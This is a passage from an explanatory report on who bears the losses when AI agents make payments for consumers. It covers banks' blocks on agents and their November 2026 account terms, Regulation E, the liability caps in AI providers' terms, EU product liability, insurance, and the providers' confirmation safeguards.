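That is a worst case, since agents will not move every dollar and people need some cash for bills. But if the banks had to pay 3% on only a tenth of the money, it would still cost them about $4.7 billion a year. In the earlier example, 1% of an agent's $200 payments go wrong, so the average loss is $2 per payment. At that rate, the banks would have to refund every mistake in more than two billion agent payments a year to lose $4.7 billion.

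The timing also suggests that liability was not the only concern. The Consumer Bankers Association held a symposium on agents' payments and consumer protection in autumn 2025, so banks had known about the liability problem for a year. The blocks came within weeks of Meta's launch in September 2026 of Muse, an assistant that could bring such agents to a huge number of people. The launch would have made all three problems more urgent, but only the threat to deposits grows as agents become more reliable.

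The banks' next steps should help show whether they are resisting agents because of liability and security or to protect their deposits. According to Beliūnas, some banks are helping to design an official way for Meta's agent to connect to them. If liability and security are the real obstacles, banks should accept an agent once its provider uses separate credentials and agrees to pay for its mistakes. A bank that accepted such an agent for shopping but still refused to let it move money to the customer's savings account elsewhere would be protecting its deposits.

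### The account terms of November 2026

Wells Fargo's new online access terms took effect on 24 November. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". It also reserves the right to block such tools. Customers accept the terms by continuing to use the service.

Citi (2026) went further in the same month, adding a Section H on outside AI agents to its online user agreement. Citi "cautions" customers against using one at all. If a customer gives an agent a password or other access anyway, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by the customer. A report on the Korean news site Wikitree, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임* (송, 2026), lists JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens among the other banks that had changed their terms.

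No agreement can take away a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so each term binds a consumer only as far as the Act allows. Some of Citi's terms probably describe the law correctly, while others go further than the law allows.

| Citi's term | Probable position under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The customer is responsible when an agent misreads instructions or exceeds its authority | Much the same, if connecting the agent counts as furnishing an access device |
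| The customer is responsible for whatever anyone does with a password that leaks from the agent | The bank bears a thief's payments, above the customer's limited share |
| Citi has no duty to investigate whether the agent had authority | The bank must investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer |
| Citi's records are conclusive unless there is "substantial evidence to the contrary" | The bank must prove that the customer authorised the transfer |

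The term on leaked passwords is the hardest to defend. It covers credentials that are "shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed" to other people or agents, so it applies to the theft in case C. The bank can't rely on the furnishing exclusion there, because the customer gave the password to the agent provider, not the thief.

Citi attached a proviso about "applicable law" to its sentence on agents that make errors or exceed their authority, but not to its sentences on leaked passwords and investigations. A court could still read the investigation term narrowly, to mean only that Citi need not check an agent's authority before it makes a payment. Regulation E doesn't require that check, so the term would be lawful if read that way.

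Citi's definition of an AI agent is also wide, including software that takes "non-autonomous action" on the customer's instruction. Read literally, this covers a password manager, and perhaps a web browser. If hackers broke into a customer's password manager and made payments, Citi could cite Section H to argue that the payments were authorised. Citi probably didn't intend this, but a customer who reads the terms might give up a valid claim.

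Many of these claims are older than AI agents. An earlier version of Citi's agreement, *TERMS & CONDITIONS*, treated any access with valid codes as "duly authorized", "regardless of the identity of the individual". Taken literally, that included access by a thief with a stolen password, but federal law overrode the term for consumers. PNC's *Zelle Terms of Use* forbid customers to share their banking credentials except in cases such as legal guardianship or a power of attorney. A customer who breaks such a rule may lose access to the service, but under Regulation E, neither carelessness nor breaching the account agreement increases a consumer's liability.

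Section H therefore changes less for consumers than its wording suggests. It may matter more for the small businesses that use the same agreement, because Regulation E doesn't protect them. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code still limits what the bank can achieve by contract. A bakery can agree that its bank's security procedure is commercially reasonable, as Citi's customers do, but a court ultimately decides whether it is.

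Wells Fargo's terms raise a subtler problem. If a bank treats an agent's request as the customer's own, the payment counts as authorised even when an outsider has hijacked the agent. It is not clear that the furnishing exclusion would go that far. The customer also needs to be able to withdraw the agent's authority. Under Regulation E, the withdrawal takes effect when the customer notifies the bank. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) gave the bank a "reasonable opportunity to act" on such a notice about a human delegate, unless the law provides otherwise, as it seems to for consumer accounts. An hour's delay would matter more with an AI agent than with a human delegate, because the agent could make dozens of payments in that time.

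The same Wells Fargo agreement offers a more promising approach by letting customers appoint human delegates, who have their own usernames and can either make transactions or only view the account. An AI agent with its own view-only login could track a user's spending but couldn't buy a $900 ticket. If it made a payment anyway, the fault would be in the bank's own system, and the bank could no longer say that the customer had supplied the means to pay.

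Customers may find it hard to test these terms in court. Wells Fargo's agreement requires arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions, so a customer with a $900 loss must usually bring the claim alone. An arbitrator's decision doesn't bind other banks or customers. Void terms can therefore stay in agreements for years and discourage customers from complaining.

The two banks also differ in how they treat their own AI tools. Citi's Section H does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides. A Citi customer whose agent makes a mistake is therefore in a better position if the agent came from Citi, which could have prevented the error. Wells Fargo holds customers responsible for what their delegates do through the bank's AI tools.

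### Regulators and attorneys general

Regulators privately welcomed the October blocks, according to Albu. By early December, PYMNTS was reporting that regulators were also examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for agents. These positions are compatible because a block prevents some losses, whereas a contract term only determines who pays for them.

As in the FTC's app store cases, much would depend on whether customers could reasonably have avoided the harm. Banks have a decent argument when an agent makes an ordinary mistake, because customers can avoid that harm by not sharing their passwords. The argument fails if a bank uses a term on leaked passwords to refuse a refund that federal law requires. Such a term might also be deceptive, since it states that customers have no claim when they do. The CFPB warned in 2024 that merely including an unenforceable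 term in a consumer contract can be deceptive. It withdrew that warning along with other guidance in 2025, but the ban on deceptive practices remains.

In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reported in September that the federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. According to Albu, some officials believe the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise an autonomous system and who is liable when it goes wrong. New York's lawsuit against Citibank over stolen logins shows that a state can act without waiting for Congress.

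### What agent providers built into their products

Companies that offer agents added safeguards well before the banks introduced their blocks. When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, the agent asked its user to confirm before it placed an order, and returned control to the user to enter payment details.

OpenAI's test of an early version without these safeguards showed why they were needed. On 100 typical tasks, the agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, according to Operator's system card, the safety document published with the product. Five of the errors were fairly serious or hard to reverse, and one was an order for the wrong food. One bad order in 100 tasks is too few to establish an error rate, and the model is long out of date, but the test shows that a provider can measure such mistakes before releasing a product.

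Other companies involved the user at different points. Google's shopping feature of November 2025 tracked the price of a product and, when it fell to the user's target, asked the user for permission before buying. That same month, Amazon let its assistant buy automatically at the target price and gave the customer 24 hours to cancel. Amazon can enforce a price limit on its own site with very little risk of error because it controls the listing, the checkout and the agent, whereas an agent that shops across the web has to interpret pages that other companies wrote.

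Amazon had also tested a "Buy for Me" feature that orders from other companies' websites. The customer approves the order on Amazon, but the other company handles returns. Perplexity's shopping service with PayPal similarly left the shop as the seller, so a chargeback would usually go to the shop. Meta's main promise for Muse is about the safety of passwords and card numbers and does not address overpriced purchases.

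### What the providers' contracts leave for the user

When a confirmation screen fails, users can recover little under the providers' general terms. OpenAI's US terms from December 2024, Google's from May 2024 and Meta's from January 2025 all disclaimed most promises about quality and capped what the company would owe. In case A, the ticket cost $500 more than the limit, and this table shows the most the user could recover of that $500 under each company's cap.

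| Company | Maximum liability in its US terms | User of a free service | User who has paid $20 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100, or the past year's fees if higher | $100 | $240 |
| Google | $200, or the past year's fees if higher | $200 | $240 |
| Meta | $100, or the past year's payments if higher | $100 | $240 |

Amazon's conditions of use set no such figure and disclaimed liability for damages of any kind, as far as the law allowed. Companies revise these documents often, and terms written for a particular payment service can be more generous.

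These maximums apply to each user's claim, so they don't cap the provider's total liability. If an agent made the same $500 mistake for 10,000 users and each claimed the $100 maximum, the provider would owe $1 million for losses of $5 million. In the earlier example, a provider that bore the full loss had a strong reason to add a confirmation step. A provider that bears a fifth of the loss has less reason to add one, especially since most users will never claim.

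A user would first have to show that the provider broke a promise, which is difficult when the provider has disclaimed guarantees of quality. But if the provider advertised that the agent never exceeds a price limit, the user could rely on that specific statement, and US consumer protection statutes may allow a claim despite the disclaimer.

European and British users are better protected. Under EU law, a digital service must match its description and work as consumers can reasonably expect, even when they provide only personal data instead of money. If it doesn't, the provider must fix it. If the provider doesn't fix it, the user can get some or all of the price back or end the contract. If an agent wrongly buys a €900 ticket, refunding a €20 subscription covers little of the loss, and national law decides whether the user can also claim the €900 as damages. UK law requires a business that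 sells a service to consumers to use reasonable care and skill. The provider can't exclude that duty, and a court can refuse to enforce an unfair cap on its liability.

### Negligence and product liability

A user who has no claim under the contract might sue the provider for negligence. The main obstacle is that US and English courts generally do not award negligence damages for purely financial loss. A user could therefore sue more easily over a laptop the agent damaged than over $900 it wasted. Courts make an exception for careless statements on which someone reasonably relied, which is how Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada.

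Product liability has the same gap. In the United States, it generally covers only injury and damage to other property. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, so an AI agent can count as a defective product even if it runs only on the provider's servers. Under the directive, an injured person doesn't need to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence.

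However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. According to its preamble, purely financial loss does not by itself create liability. A user could claim if a hijacked agent erased the family's photographs, but not if it sent €900 to a stranger. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

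### What a bank could recover

A bank that refunds a customer also has difficulty recovering the money from the agent provider, because it usually has no contract with the provider. It might take over the customer's claim against the provider, but the limits in the customer's contract would still apply.

American banks have previously sued other companies for negligence to recover such losses, after thieves stole card numbers from those companies' computers. In *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* (2013), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let card issuers continue a claim against a payment processor under New Jersey law. It reasoned that the processor could have foreseen exactly which banks would lose money, and that the issuers might otherwise have no remedy. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), the Seventh Circuit rejected a similar claim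 against a supermarket chain because the card networks' contracts already provided a way to divide the losses.

A bank whose customers shared passwords with an agent could argue that the 2018 case differs from its own, because no network contract connects it with the agent's provider. The provider would reply that the bank could have blocked the agent. Neither court considered software that a customer had let into an account. This uncertainty gives banks another reason to insist on a contract before they give an agent access, and it makes the October blocks look more reasonable than they would from the deposit figures alone.

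### Insurance

Insurance could help providers pay, but the policies most companies already hold offer little cover for an agent's bad purchases. General liability insurance in the United States mainly covers injury and property damage. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A provider would more likely rely on a professional liability or cyber policy, if the insurer accepts the risk.

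In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, through a company called Armilla, for legal claims against businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Such a policy requires someone to measure how the tool normally performs, and those measurements could provide the error rates that disputes over agents now lack. The cover would be less useful against a sudden attack on every copy of an agent, because all of the insurer's customers who rely on that agent would claim at once.

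Payment law places no general duty on providers to insure against their agents' mistakes, outside the EU and UK rules for licensed payment initiation services. American Express's protection against agents' errors works somewhat like insurance for cardholders, though the card company itself pays.

### Why nobody can count the disputes

An insurer would also want to know how many agent payments end in a dispute. Card network statistics can't easily show this, because they mix agents' mistakes with ordinary fraud and complaints about purchases. Banks' figures would miss many payments that agents made with a customer's password.

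The number of disputes would also be a poor measure of losses. A customer who has read Citi's new terms may not complain about a payment that the bank is legally required to refund. Another may accept a $60 mistake because using the agent is convenient. A fall in complaints after a bank changes its terms would therefore be no evidence that agents have become safer.

The figures also don't show how much people are willing to delegate. The blocked logins at Schwab reflect both limited demand and the difficulty of getting in. Some customers clearly want agents working in their accounts badly enough to break their banks' rules, but a user who shares a password to track spending has not necessarily agreed to unattended purchases.

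### Which safeguards come from loss rules

The banks' blocks are partly a response to the rules on who bears losses, at least at Bank of America, which tied its restriction to liability. They also reflect concerns about deposits and ordinary security. The November terms respond more directly to the loss rules but do little for safety. They may persuade some customers not to share passwords, but they do nothing to make an agent obey a $400 limit.

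The card networks' requirements are more clearly connected to the risk. Visa's conditions for approved platforms cover the facts that an issuer and a merchant would argue over in a dispute, and American Express limits its protection to registered agents and authenticated requests. Both companies can exclude an agent from their networks, and both have set conditions on how agents behave.

The AI providers' own confirmation steps are harder to explain by liability under payment rules. OpenAI's first agent asked before buying, although no payment rule clearly made OpenAI pay for a wrong order. OpenAI may have wanted to protect its reputation, since a few stories about mistaken $900 ticket purchases could have frightened many users away from an unfamiliar product. It may also have had in mind the refunds that Apple and Google paid for children's purchases.

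Reputation is a weaker safeguard once people are used to agents. An agent is useful mainly because it can act while its user is busy, and every request for confirmation reduces that benefit. Amazon's automatic purchases already let users cancel afterwards instead of approving beforehand. That works for goods that haven't shipped, but it would work badly for a bank transfer to a stranger, which may be impossible to reverse a minute later.
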